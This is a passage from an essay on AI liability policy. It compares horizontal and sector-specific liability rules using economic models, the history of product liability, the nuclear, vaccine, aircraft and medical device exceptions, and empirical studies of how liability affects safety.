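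Contracts may also stop liability from passing back to the developer. The Future of Life Institute claims that developers usually leave liability with their business customers, and people who work with these contracts offer some support for this. According to IAPP's *Contracting around AI reading the fine print*, AI vendors typically start by disclaiming or capping their own liability for indirect losses while leaving the customer's liability unlimited, though customers can buy higher caps with more expensive plans. National Law Review's *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* (2025) describes businesses that are responsible for failures of systems they cannot fully audit or control. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, argues in an article for CEPA, a policy institute, that start-ups may have to accept such terms to get a model, and calls for legal limits on unfair clauses.

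A disclaimer does not by itself make a model less safe. In the competitive market that Hay and Spier analyze, a solvent deployer that had signed away its right to recover anything would still pay extra for a safer model, because it would bear the accident costs itself. Disclaimers reduce safety more when the deployer cannot judge how safe a model is or has few other suppliers.

*Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability* (Hua and Spier, 2019) shows that a seller with market power may make its product too dangerous even when every buyer can see the risk. Such a seller designs for the customer who is only just willing to buy. For example, suppose a safety feature costs $2 per customer and saves light users $1 and heavy users $5. If there are equal numbers of each, the feature saves $3 on average, so it is worth having. But a seller that charges everyone the same price and wants to keep its light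 users can raise the price by only $1, so it leaves the feature out.

The seller will not offer to pay for accidents either. Heavy users would benefit most from that promise. If they also value the product most, the seller would be giving a discount to the customers it wants to charge more. It therefore disclaims liability and spends too little on safety. Hua and Spier conclude that product liability and limits on disclaimers can correct this. Their result probably applies less to developers that charge by the amount of text processed, because heavy users of those models already pay more.

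### Two models of developers and deployers

Two recent papers apply this reasoning to AI. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses money or reputation and the developer loses nothing. The developer first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates a fee with the developer, decides whether to add safety training of its own, and chooses how much to sell.

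Tsoy measures safety training by the number of examples in it. If the developer uses n examples and a firm adds f of its own, the firm's chatbot is as safe as if it had been trained on f + n^ρ examples suited to its task. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means the developer's general training carries over better. Accident costs fall as this total rises, but more and more slowly.

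The developer has a reason to invest even though it pays for no accidents, because firms will pay higher fees for a safer model. But each negotiation divides the gain, so the developer keeps only part of what its work is worth. For example, suppose a developer sells subscriptions and captures half of the gain, ρ is also one half, and the firms do some training themselves. Tsoy's formulas imply that the developer will then do about a quarter of the training that would maximise the whole industry's profit. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid the developer to do more, but each negotiates alone.

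This shortfall does not always make the chatbots less safe. As long as the firms do some training themselves, they make up for whatever the developer leaves out, and the main loss is that they all pay for similar work. Competition even leads them to train more than would maximize their joint profits. But this holds only if a firm's training can replace the developer's. That may be true of advice about bookings, but a hospital that can't retrain a model can't make up for work on deception that the developer left out.

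Tsoy also considers making the developer liable for accidents. This makes safety training more valuable because each accident costs the developer more, but it also makes the business less profitable, so firms sell less and have less to gain from making the product safer. Investment in safety training rises if training can prevent most of the added cost, and falls if most of that cost is unavoidable.

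Tsoy finds that safety does not change if the law only moves part of the firms' existing liability to the developer. The developer raises its fees to cover its new costs, and everyone's profit stays the same. In this model, safety therefore depends on the total amount of liability rather than on which party is liable. This supports the view that gaps in coverage are the main problem with sector rules, but only where deployers can pay and fees adjust freely.

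Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that decrease predictably with more training data. The results may apply reasonably well to errors such as bad travel advice, but they provide little evidence about an accident that would bankrupt both the deployer and the developer.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reports a more worrying result about rules that apply only to deployers. The paper considers a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a deployer that adapts it to one field. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the developer, the deployer or both.

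In the paper's simplest example, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. If the developer and deployer share revenue equally, each contributes 0.25. Now suppose the regulator requires the deployer's product to reach 0.49, slightly below its current level. Because the deployer must meet this requirement whatever the developer does, the developer contributes nothing and leaves the deployer to do all the work. The developer's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.245, the deployer's falls almost to zero, and the product's safety level drops from 0.5 to 0.49.

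Safety falls only slightly here, but a large share of the safety work shifts away from the developer, the one firm that could do it for every field at once. Laufer and colleagues prove that, under their cost assumptions, some weak minimum standard for deployers always has this effect if both firms receive part of the revenue. A standard at or above the unregulated level of safety cannot lower safety. Standards for both firms can do much better. With a minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the final product, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they did without regulation, because neither can leave the work to the other.

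In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard never reduces the developer's investment, and one below the level that firms would choose anyway changes nothing. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simplified costs and to their not modelling competition between deployers directly. Neither paper tests its predictions against real firms, so it is unclear which is closer to the truth.

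Laufer and colleagues study minimum standards rather than liability, but such standards resemble negligence. Under negligence, a deployer that meets a lenient standard of care has no legal reason to pay the developer for a safer model, whereas a strictly liable deployer still has one. If weak standards do backfire, the sector rule most likely to reduce developers' spending on alignment is one that requires a little care from deployers and nothing from developers.

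## Why did product liability become general, and why were some industries taken out?

A century ago, American product liability had the kind of gaps that narrow sector rules would leave today. A maker owed a duty of care mainly to its direct buyers. New York's courts made an exception for a mislabelled poison in 1852, then extended it to other dangerous things one at a time, including a badly built scaffold and a restaurant's coffee urn.

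The New York Court of Appeals' *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916) replaced this list with a principle. Donald MacPherson was thrown from his Buick when the wooden spokes of a wheel crumbled. Buick argued that it owed a duty only to the dealer it had sold the car to. Judge Benjamin Cardozo replied that the dealer was the one person almost certain not to use the car. He held that if a product is likely to endanger life when carelessly made, its maker owes a duty of care to everyone it expects to use the product without testing it again.

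Buick now had a legal reason to protect drivers it had never dealt with. It had bought the wheel from another firm, and the court held that a carmaker must put such parts through "ordinary and simple tests". The dissenting judge noted that the supplier had delivered 80,000 wheels without a known case of bad wood, but the majority held that a supplier's good reputation did not replace inspection. The majority left open whether MacPherson could have sued the wheel maker. An AI developer that supplies a carmaker with a model for its cars is in the same position as the wheel maker.

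### From carelessness to defect

MacPherson still had to prove that Buick had been careless. Gladys Escola, the waitress in the Supreme Court of California's *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944), could not point to any careless act, and a colleague had thrown away the broken bottle. The majority let the jury infer negligence from the bottle's explosion, partly because of evidence about testing. The glass company tested about one new bottle in 600 by holding it for a minute at 450 pounds per square inch, at least nine times the normal pressure. The bottler reused bottles without repeating this test. The court said that if used bottles developed hidden flaws, the bottler had to test them again, and should not reuse them if testing was impractical.

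Justice Traynor agreed with the result but wanted manufacturers to pay for injuries from defects even when they had been careful. California already imposed criminal liability without fault for selling unwholesome food, and he saw no reason to protect the public from bad food but not from other defective goods. He also argued that manufacturers could anticipate some hazards, and could insure against the rest and spread the cost across their customers. These arguments apply to almost any manufactured product, which helps explain why the rule became general.

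Traynor's rule would have led a bottler to compare the cost of retesting bottles with the cost of injuries. Suppose one refilled bottle in a million explodes and each injury costs $20,000. The expected harm is then 2 cents a bottle, so the bottler would retest if a reliable test cost less than that, even if no other bottler did.

The Supreme Court of California adopted Traynor's view in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc* (1963). William Greenman's wife had given him a combined saw, drill and lathe. A piece of wood flew out of the lathe and hit his forehead, and his experts blamed inadequate screws. The manufacturer argued that he had waited too long to notify it of a breach of warranty. Writing for a unanimous court, Traynor held that a maker is strictly liable for injuries from defective products, regardless of the rules of sales law. Makers could therefore no longer rely on a long chain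 of resale, a missed deadline or a disclaimer to avoid paying for injuries caused by poor testing.

The court supported its rule by listing products for which other courts had already imposed such liability, including a grinding wheel, hair dye, a skirt, a vaccine, a surgical pin and an aeroplane. Within half a century, Congress or the Supreme Court had limited liability for many vaccines, medical devices and aeroplanes.

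In 1965 the American Law Institute put the rule into section 402A of its second *Restatement of Torts*. The vast majority of states have since adopted that section, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter for law students. The section, as given in the American Law Institute's *Products Liability*, makes a seller liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect even if the seller took "all possible care", so a good testing record was no longer a complete defence.

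However, the American Law Institute took no position on harm to people other than users and consumers, on products that buyers would substantially change, or on components. California's highest court extended the rule to bystanders in 1969, and most other states did the same. All three questions matter to the developer of a general-purpose model, because the model may harm strangers and customers may retrain it or build it into their own products.

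### The partial return to reasonableness

The drafters of section 402A were thinking almost entirely of manufacturing defects, such as a flawed bottle among sound ones. Twerski and Henderson (2009), in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, explain that few ordinary design cases reached juries before the 1970s. When they did, courts had to decide whether a product that worked as intended should have been safer. Most courts decided this by weighing risks against costs, though they still called it strict liability.

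Twerski and Henderson were the principal drafters of the third *Restatement*'s volume on product liability, which the institute published in 1998. It keeps strict liability for manufacturing defects but requires proof of a reasonable alternative design for design defects. They took this test from Learned Hand's negligence formula but left the word "negligence" out of the rule because they did not want to be remembered as "the guys who tried to kill strict products liability".

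The rule's drafters, who are hardly neutral, say that almost all American courts now require proof of an alternative design in practice. Clune (2024) describes more disagreement, with some states still asking whether a product was as safe as consumers would expect. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, the 1998 text helped shrink liability after decades of growth.

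Under the design test, courts also compare a product only with a safer version of the same product, and do not consider whether that kind of product should be sold at all. Twerski and Henderson call liability for selling a whole kind of product "category liability" and report that American courts have never imposed it. A claimant who thinks that a developer should not have released any autonomous agent would therefore probably lose, unless a safer agent was feasible. As a result, product liability has little effect on activity levels.

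*Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (1998), a Massachusetts case about silicone breast implants, shows what the new approach meant for testing. The original manufacturer had run few animal studies and no clinical ones. Its silicone gel had failed a 90-day toxicity test, but the company kept using it, apparently without repeating the test. The court upheld a negligence verdict.

The court also changed Massachusetts law, which had presumed that a maker knew every risk of its product, even those that nobody could have discovered. From then on, a maker had to warn only of risks that were reasonably foreseeable or that reasonable testing would have revealed. A firm therefore cannot escape liability by choosing not to test. But inadequate testing is not a separate ground for liability. The court cited an earlier decision that a failure to test is irrelevant unless the test would have produced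 useful information. It could be hard to prove that an AI evaluation nobody ran would have done so.

The court reasoned that liability should encourage only what firms can do, and no firm can warn of an unknowable risk. That is true, but a firm can also do research that makes more risks knowable, or sell less until it has done that research. The old presumption gave firms a financial reason to do both.

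### Thalidomide and the European rule

The main impetus for reform in Europe was thalidomide, which the West German company Grünenthal began selling as a sedative in 1957. Many women took it for morning sickness. By the time the company withdrew it in 1961, it had caused severe malformations in about 10,000 children worldwide. West German law had not required Grünenthal to prove the drug safe before selling it. Under ordinary tort law, a claimant would have had to show that the company had been careless by the standards of the time. A criminal trial ended in 1970 without a verdict, after the company agreed to pay the victims 100 million marks.

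German courts had meanwhile made claims over products in general easier to win. In a 1968 case about a contaminated poultry vaccine, the Federal Court of Justice required the manufacturer to prove that it had not been at fault. The legislature went further for medicines with the Medicines Act of 1976, which required official approval before sale and made manufacturers liable without fault, up to set limits, for medically unacceptable side effects. Manufacturers had to hold insurance or another guarantee to cover this liability, and they could not avoid it by showing that nobody could have discovered the danger. They therefore had a reason to look for risks beyond those regulators had told them to test for.

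The general rule came nine years later, when the European Community's 1985 directive made producers in every member state liable for defective products without proof of fault. The directive let injured people keep their rights under existing special liability systems, such as Germany's for medicines, and left out nuclear accidents covered by international conventions. It also included a development-risk defence, which member states could remove. In countries that kept the defence, a producer had less reason to investigate unknown dangers than a German drug company did.

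The directive originally let member states exempt unprocessed farm products. The Community removed that exemption in 1999, after the crisis over BSE, or "mad cow disease". Lawmakers can therefore remove exceptions to a general rule as well as add them. The EU replaced the directive in 2024.

### Nuclear power

The American exceptions mostly reduced makers' liability. Congress passed the earliest, the Price-Anderson Act, in 1957, before strict product liability had spread. EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability* says the high cost of insurance was holding back private investment in nuclear power. According to a report prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), the Act was meant both to guarantee money for victims and to remove barriers to private companies. It originally capped damages at $560 million,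 and the government was to pay most of that.

Congress has since moved most of the cost to the industry. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that reactor owners must take on all liability for nuclear damage to the public. Under this arrangement, called channelling, the owner is responsible even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. After a severe release of radiation, owners must also give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness.

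The money comes in two layers. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance, which cost an average of about $1.5 million per site in 2025, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. A surcharge can raise that limit by 5%, which brings the total for both layers to about $16.3 billion. Congress would decide whether to pay for anything above that.

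This arrangement compensates victims better than it deters owners. Every owner pays the same shared charge, about 1% of the second layer for each reactor, whether or not its own reactor failed. Owners pay no damages for harm above the cap, so the cap affects a rich firm much as a lack of assets affects a poor one. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damages to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster exceeded $90 billion. Liability for a similar three-reactor accident in the United States would be capped at $47.8 billion.

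The threat of losing the reactor is probably a stronger incentive. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, while cleaning up the site cost about $1 billion. The NRC then required owners to insure each site for clean-up, and the minimum coverage is now $1.06 billion. The NRC also licenses reactors and can shut them down.

Sharing the cost also gives owners a reason to watch one another, because each could owe up to $165.9 million per reactor if another owner has an accident. In 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. Trout argues that channelling also helps insurers act as private regulators. He says they are most useful in this role for catastrophes that injure strangers, because market pressure is weakest in those cases.

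Some terms of the Act serve more to encourage construction than to deter accidents. For example, a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would count as a single reactor for the shared charge, which would cut its maximum payment from $995.6 million to $165.9 million.

### Childhood vaccines

Some vaccines cannot be made completely safe. The American Law Institute's *Special Liability of Seller of Product for Physical Harm to User*, a comment on section 402A, gives the example of the early rabies vaccine, which often did serious harm but was worth selling because rabies is fatal. The comment did not prevent lawsuits over the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), claimants filed nine suits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the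 market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Production problems then led to shortages.

Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which required families to claim first from a federal fund, through a special court. If an injury appears on an official list and began within a stated time after vaccination, the family does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it. A tax on each dose pays for the fund. At first Congress set a higher tax on vaccines it expected to produce more claims, at $4.56 a dose for the whooping cough combination and 29 cents for polio. In 1997 it replaced these rates with a flat 75 cents for each disease a vaccine prevents. A manufacturer could not reduce its tax under either version by making its vaccine safer than a rival's.

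Families who reject the fund's decision can still sue over a contaminated batch and, in some circumstances, over poor warnings. The risk of these lawsuits still gives manufacturers a reason to control quality in the factory. But in *Bruesewitz* the Supreme Court held that families cannot sue over a vaccine's design, and the justices disagreed about what would then lead manufacturers to improve it. Justice Antonin Scalia, for the majority, pointed to federal licensing, the monitoring of side effects and the health department's duty to promote safer vaccines. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the licensing agency does not require manufacturers to use the best available design.

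Her objection is strong because licensing sets only a minimum. In the 1990s, after the Act had limited their liability, manufacturers did replace the whooping cough component with one that caused fewer reactions. But parents and health officials had pressed for that change for years, and a less notorious vaccine might not have attracted the same attention.

### Small aircraft

American manufacturers delivered nearly 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1993. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986 and blamed the cost of liability. Small planes can fly for decades, so a manufacturer that sold few new ones was still paying for accidents involving thousands of old ones.

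The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 generally bars lawsuits against a plane's manufacturer over accidents that happen more than 18 years after the plane was first delivered. It covers planes that have fewer than 20 seats and do not fly scheduled passenger services. Each new part has its own 18-year period. The limit does not protect a manufacturer that concealed safety information from the Federal Aviation Administration. People injured on the ground can also still sue, which fits Polinsky and Shavell's exception for bystanders.

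A manufacturer designing a new plane still faces 18 years of ordinary liability. At a 5% interest rate, a dollar of damages due in 18 years is worth only 42 cents today, so later accidents would have influenced the design less anyway. The 18-year limit probably matters more when a manufacturer discovers a fault in planes already past it, because paying for repairs won't reduce the damages it owes. The FAA can order owners to make repairs, and federal investigators examine crashes, but both depend partly on what the manufacturer tells them.

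### Approved medical devices

The exception for medical devices came from a law meant to make them safer. After the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, injured thousands of women, Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. The amendments required manufacturers to get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling the riskiest new devices, and barred states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones.

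In 1996 a balloon catheter made by Medtronic burst while a doctor was treating Charles Riegel's blocked artery. The Riegels sued over the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that federal law pre-empted (displaced) those claims. The majority reasoned that a state court would be imposing an additional requirement if it found an approved design defective. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing that Congress was trying to protect patients and had not meant to take away their right to sue.

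The decision covers only devices that have gone through full approval, a review that took the FDA an average of 1,200 hours per device. Most devices go through a quicker process, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices this way and gave full approval to 32. Manufacturers that use the quicker process can generally still be sued under state law. Of the four exceptions, this one comes closest to rewarding testing before sale with protection from liability.

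The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) says FDA review makes development more disciplined and provides an outside appraisal. After approval, a manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries, the FDA can withdraw its approval, and patients can sue if the manufacturer has broken federal rules. But a manufacturer that discovers a safer design owes no damages for continuing to sell the approved one.

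Approval does not always bring this protection. In *Wyeth v. Levine*, a year after *Riegel*, the Supreme Court allowed a patient's claim over the warnings on an FDA-approved drug, partly because Congress had not written a similar pre-emption clause for prescription drugs.

### Does AI resemble the excepted industries?

America and Europe both usually have a general rule with exceptions, but the American exceptions are weak evidence that special rules lead to more care. Congress wanted private companies to build reactors, vaccine makers to stay in business and factories to produce small planes again. A legislature could reasonably decide that each of these aims was worth some loss of deterrence, but Congress did not design the resulting laws to make developers test more.

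Dickinson (2026) warns in *Law Proofing the Future* that laws written for a particular technology tend to favour established companies, because those companies have the most influence over the drafting. He uses this to argue against new restrictions and for general law. The same reasoning should make legislators suspicious of special protection from liability. Germany's Medicines Act is a counterexample, since it made an established industry liable for more than the general law did, though it was passed only after a disaster.

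Companies in all four excepted industries need a federal agency's approval before they can sell or operate their products. The NRC licenses reactors, the FDA licenses vaccines and approves the riskiest devices, and the FAA certifies aircraft designs. These requirements stayed in place when Congress or the courts limited liability. No American agency has to approve a frontier model before release, although the Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models. The RISE Act would reduce liability for qualifying developers that publish documents about their models, without the safeguard of prior approval that the other industries kept.

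AI developers have not yet faced a crisis like the one in vaccines. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from general business policies, which recalls the insurance problems of the 1950s and 1980s, but several companies still compete to release frontier models. If insurance became so scarce that companies withdrew useful models, the case for a fund or a cap would be stronger. But the vaccine fund would be hard to copy because it relies on a list of known injuries that usually appear within a stated time. Nobody could write such a list for a model that drafts medication orders, drives cars and operates computers.

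An 18-year limit would make little difference to most commercial models, which developers replace within a few years. It might matter for open-weight models, because people can keep using copies that the developer cannot recall. Even then, the developer would remain liable for the period when most of the use, and probably most of the harm, occurred.

Nuclear power is the closest comparison for catastrophic harm from AI, because either technology could cause more damage than one company can pay for. But a reactor stays in one place under one operator, so it is usually clear whose reactor caused the harm. An AI model may run on many companies' systems at once, and some of those companies may have retrained it.

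The industries taken out of the general rule also have clear boundaries. A court can tell whether a product is a vaccine or a small plane, and the rule still covers everything else. An exception for general-purpose AI would apply in every field where people use the models. As more products contain AI, the exception could remove much of the general protection that courts built over half a century.

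## What have studies measured about liability and safety?

The economic model predicts how firms respond to liability, but their actual response is hard to measure because few firms publish what they spend on safety and accident rates change for many other reasons. Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*, reviews two early American attempts. George Priest compared the growth of product lawsuits with deaths and emergency-room visits, and saw no effect on safety. His figures did not separate injuries caused by defective products from other injuries, so the total could have risen just because people bought more things. John Graham found no link between deaths in cars and the number of published court decisions about how well cars protect people in a crash. But most lawsuits settle out of court. If the threat of lawsuits had led every carmaker to settle and to build safer cars, Graham would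 have counted few decisions and missed the law's effect on safety.

Later researchers looked for changes in liability that affected some people or products but not others. The studies below measure several of the responses that the choice between a horizontal and a sector-specific rule depends on, but none compares the two kinds of rule.

### Drivers and their insurers

The clearest evidence that liability affects how carefully people act comes from studies of drivers. In the 1970s, 16 American states replaced ordinary negligence law with "no-fault" systems, which reduced what careless drivers had to pay. Under these systems, injured people claim on their own insurance and can sue the other driver only if their injuries or costs pass a threshold.

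Most states that adopted no-fault laws made insurance compulsory at the same time, and earlier researchers had not separated the effects of the two changes. Some found that no-fault laws increased traffic deaths, others found no effect, and one pair found a decrease. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1970 to 1998. They compared no-fault states with states that had only made insurance compulsory, to isolate the effect of reduced liability. They controlled for national trends, lasting differences between states, and factors such as income and unemployment.

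They estimate that no-fault laws increased road deaths by about 6%, which would be 2,400 to 3,200 more deaths a year nationwide. Deaths also rose more where the threshold for suing was higher. But when they looked only at the four-year window around each law, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

These drivers had been liable only for negligence, so the study cannot show whether strict liability would have made them even more careful. It does suggest that liability matters even to people who already have a strong reason to be careful, as drivers do because they could die in a crash. An AI developer's managers do not face that danger when a hospital's model gets a dose wrong.

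Cohen and Dehejia also found that insurance can weaken the incentive. Deaths rose by about 2% for each percentage point by which compulsory insurance reduced the share of uninsured drivers, presumably because newly insured drivers no longer had to pay for the harm they caused. However, some direct estimates of the laws' effect on deaths showed an increase and others a decrease. They suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured, now illegally, may have driven more carefully.

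An insurer can restore some of the lost incentive by charging careless customers more or inspecting what they do. Whether insurers do this well enough is disputed, and cybersecurity has become a test case for AI, as in Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff's 2025 paper *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance: Lessons From Cybersecurity*. Trout, who is more hopeful about insurance, sets out the sceptics' general case that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, failed to coordinate with one another, and encouraged policyholders to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. But insurers have also sometimes enforced safety codes, audited their customers and paid for safety research.

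These are lists of cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often insurance makes firms safer. The box-ticking is still worth taking seriously, because the theory of care predicts it when an outsider can verify only some precautions. If an insurer rewards a developer for having a written testing policy, the developer may improve the document without improving its tests.

### Research by manufacturers

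Manufacturers can also respond to liability by inventing safer products. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared American manufacturing firms' liability costs with their spending on research and development (R&D). At the average level of liability costs, liability increased R&D spending relative to firm size by 15%. The effect was positive at low and moderate levels of liability but negative at very high ones. Geistfeld reports that ten industry groups were at or near the turning point in the mid-1980s.

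The same product liability law applied to all these industries, yet more liability would probably have increased research in some and reduced it in others. This is an argument for adjusting a general rule in fields where liability is unusually high compared with sales, but it doesn't require a separate rule for every field.

The link was stronger for research into products than into production processes. Viscusi and Moore note that this fits the growing importance of design-defect claims. These are also the product claims most likely to arise over AI models.

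Viscusi and Moore's comparison is weaker evidence than evidence from a change in the law would be. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (2012), Viscusi accepts that causation is difficult to establish. He and Moore had also found that industries with rapid technological change had high liability costs relative to sales, which he thinks is because courts dislike novel technologies. Whatever the reason, research may lead to liability as well as liability leading to research, and some of the 15% could reflect that.

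R&D is also much broader than safety work. If an AI developer spent 15% more on research because of liability, some of the money might go into alignment and some into making the model more capable.

Executives' accounts suggest that liability encourages some safety work. Geistfeld describes a 1987 survey in which Egon Zehnder International, a recruitment firm, interviewed 101 senior executives at the largest public companies in the United States. Over half the companies had added safety features because of concerns about liability, and over half had increased their R&D spending. About 20% had decided not to introduce new products. Geistfeld considers this survey the most reliable of its kind because so many executives responded, although it depends on what they chose to report.

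There is also some evidence that the liability of a product's users can influence its maker. In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) summarise their earlier finding that medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability for malpractice. Their explanation is that doctors who face more liability want more devices that prevent injuries, which gives manufacturers a reason to develop them. A hospital's liability could influence AI developers in the same way.

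### Suppliers that left the implant market

Galasso and Luo mainly study a case in which liability reduced innovation. In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants. Surgeons then noticed that its implants were breaking up and damaging bone, and in June 1990 it went bankrupt. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied a polymer for the implants. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from all of them. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

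Other suppliers faced lawsuits over silicone breast implants around the same time. DuPont stopped selling materials for any permanent implants, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In a survey for the device industry, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

Galasso and Luo measured the effect using 46,645 medical device patents that inventors applied for between 1985 and 1995. They compared categories made up mostly of implants with other device categories, leaving out jaw and breast implants so that the failure of those products would not drive the result. Patenting in the two groups followed similar trends before 1990. Afterwards, implant patenting was 36% lower than if it had kept pace with the other devices. It also fell among American firms relative to foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials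 elsewhere. This suggests that the loss of suppliers mattered, since American and foreign firms faced similar lawsuits over implants they sold in the United States.

Patents measure invention, so they cannot show whether patients were safer. Having fewer new implants may have meant fewer failures inside patients, but it may also have left some patients with worse implants. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices would have been worth at least $4.1 billion a year, but they do not weigh this against any gain in safety. The final version of their paper, published in 2022, reports the same overall pattern.

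The paper includes a simple model of the suppliers' decision. Suppose a unit of material costs nothing to produce and is worth between 0 and 1 to each implant maker, with the values spread evenly. The supplier earns most by charging 0.5, at which half of the implant makers buy. If each sale also brings expected legal costs of 0.5, the best price rises to 0.75 and only a quarter buy. If the legal costs exceed 1, no implant maker will pay enough to cover them and the supplier leaves the market. If it has to charge all industries the same price, it leaves at even lower legal costs, because raising that price to cover implants would drive away customers in other industries.

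### How far is an AI developer like DuPont?

Galasso and Luo suggest that the same problem could easily arise in AI. They expect suppliers of general-purpose inputs to withdraw when harm is hard to predict and many of their customers are small firms that would go bankrupt if sued. A start-up that runs a companion chatbot on another company's model could go bankrupt as Vitek did, leaving the model's developer as the defendant with money.

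However, DuPont gave up almost no revenue by leaving the implant market. Polymers for implants brought suppliers about 0.005% of what they earned from other industries. A developer that earned a tenth of its revenue from hospitals would have far more reason to stay, and to make its model safer so that it could afford the liability. Developers are more likely to withdraw from small and risky fields, which might include chatbots for teenagers.

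The more important difference is that DuPont could do little to reduce its liability by taking more care. It sold a standard material, told implant makers to rely on their own medical judgement, and won at every trial. Most of what it paid went on its legal defence. An AI developer can retrain its model, test it on medical questions or restrict what it does, so liability can lead it to take precautions before it gives up on a field. But the developer's position is more like DuPont's when the harm comes mainly from a deployer's changes to the model, or when the developer would have to spend heavily on lawyers even to win.

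The case also weakens the argument that a horizontal rule stops a developer from reducing its liability by leaving one field. American product liability law already applied to DuPont's sales in every industry, yet the company left only the industry where claims far exceeded revenue. A developer could respond to a horizontal AI rule in the same way, although it would still be liable in the fields where it stayed.

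Liability from one small field also seems to have had little effect on the suppliers' general research. Galasso and Luo found no significant change in polymer patenting, even at DuPont. Similarly, liability in a field that provides very little of an AI developer's revenue might not damage its general research, but might also do little to improve the alignment of its main model.

Congress responded with a rule for this sector alone, the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which protected suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or producing the implants. Implant patenting recovered gradually, starting four to five years later, although Galasso and Luo offer this as an illustration, not a precise estimate of the Act's effect. A similar exemption for AI would protect a developer that sold general access to its model and left hospitals to adapt it. That might keep the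 model available to hospitals. But unlike a polymer, a model can be deceptive or careless because of how its developer trained it, and the exemption would protect the developer even then.

Lawsuits against the makers of finished devices had a more limited effect. Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, combined data on lawsuits with data on new products from leading device firms. After lawsuits over one category of device, both the defendants and other firms in that category introduced fewer new products. The decline did not spread to other categories, and the firms did not patent less. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if each device needs its own safety work. AI models share more between fields, so the effects of liability, whether increases or decreases, might spread further.

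Firms can also keep a risky business going by deliberately placing it in a small company with too few assets to pay damages. Geistfeld cites a study by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, who found that rising liability appears to have increased the number of small corporations in hazardous industries between 1967 and 1980. An AI developer might do the same with a sector product, such as a medical assistant, so a sector rule that made only the product's seller liable would be easy to avoid.

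### Small aircraft and the people who fly them

A 1994 law ended most claims against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used this change to study how liability affects the users of a product. The manufacturers had designed these planes long before the law passed, so it could not change the designs. Any sudden change in accidents therefore probably came from the owners and pilots, who could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer.

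In the 2008 version of the paper, Helland and Tabarrok drew a sample of 20,000 aircraft from a registry of more than 210,000 and followed them from 1982 to 2003. They compared planes on either side of the 18-year limit, before and after the law, allowing for model, year of manufacture and the general effect of age. The annual risk of an accident fell by about 11%, from roughly 7.4 to 6.6 per thousand planes. They found almost the same fall when they looked only at planes that turned 18 after the law had passed. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, and the effect disappeared, as expected if the law caused the fall. In Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a blog post about the published paper, Tabarrok gives a final estimate of 13.6% for the fall.

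The planes' owners seem to have taken more care. They retired old aircraft sooner and flew less at night. To study other precautions, Helland and Tabarrok had to use accident reports, which are a biased source because careful pilots have fewer accidents. They concentrated on accidents that investigators blamed on the weather alone, which come closer to affecting pilots at random. After the law, more of the crews in these accidents wore seat belts and filed flight plans, and more of the planes had been inspected recently.

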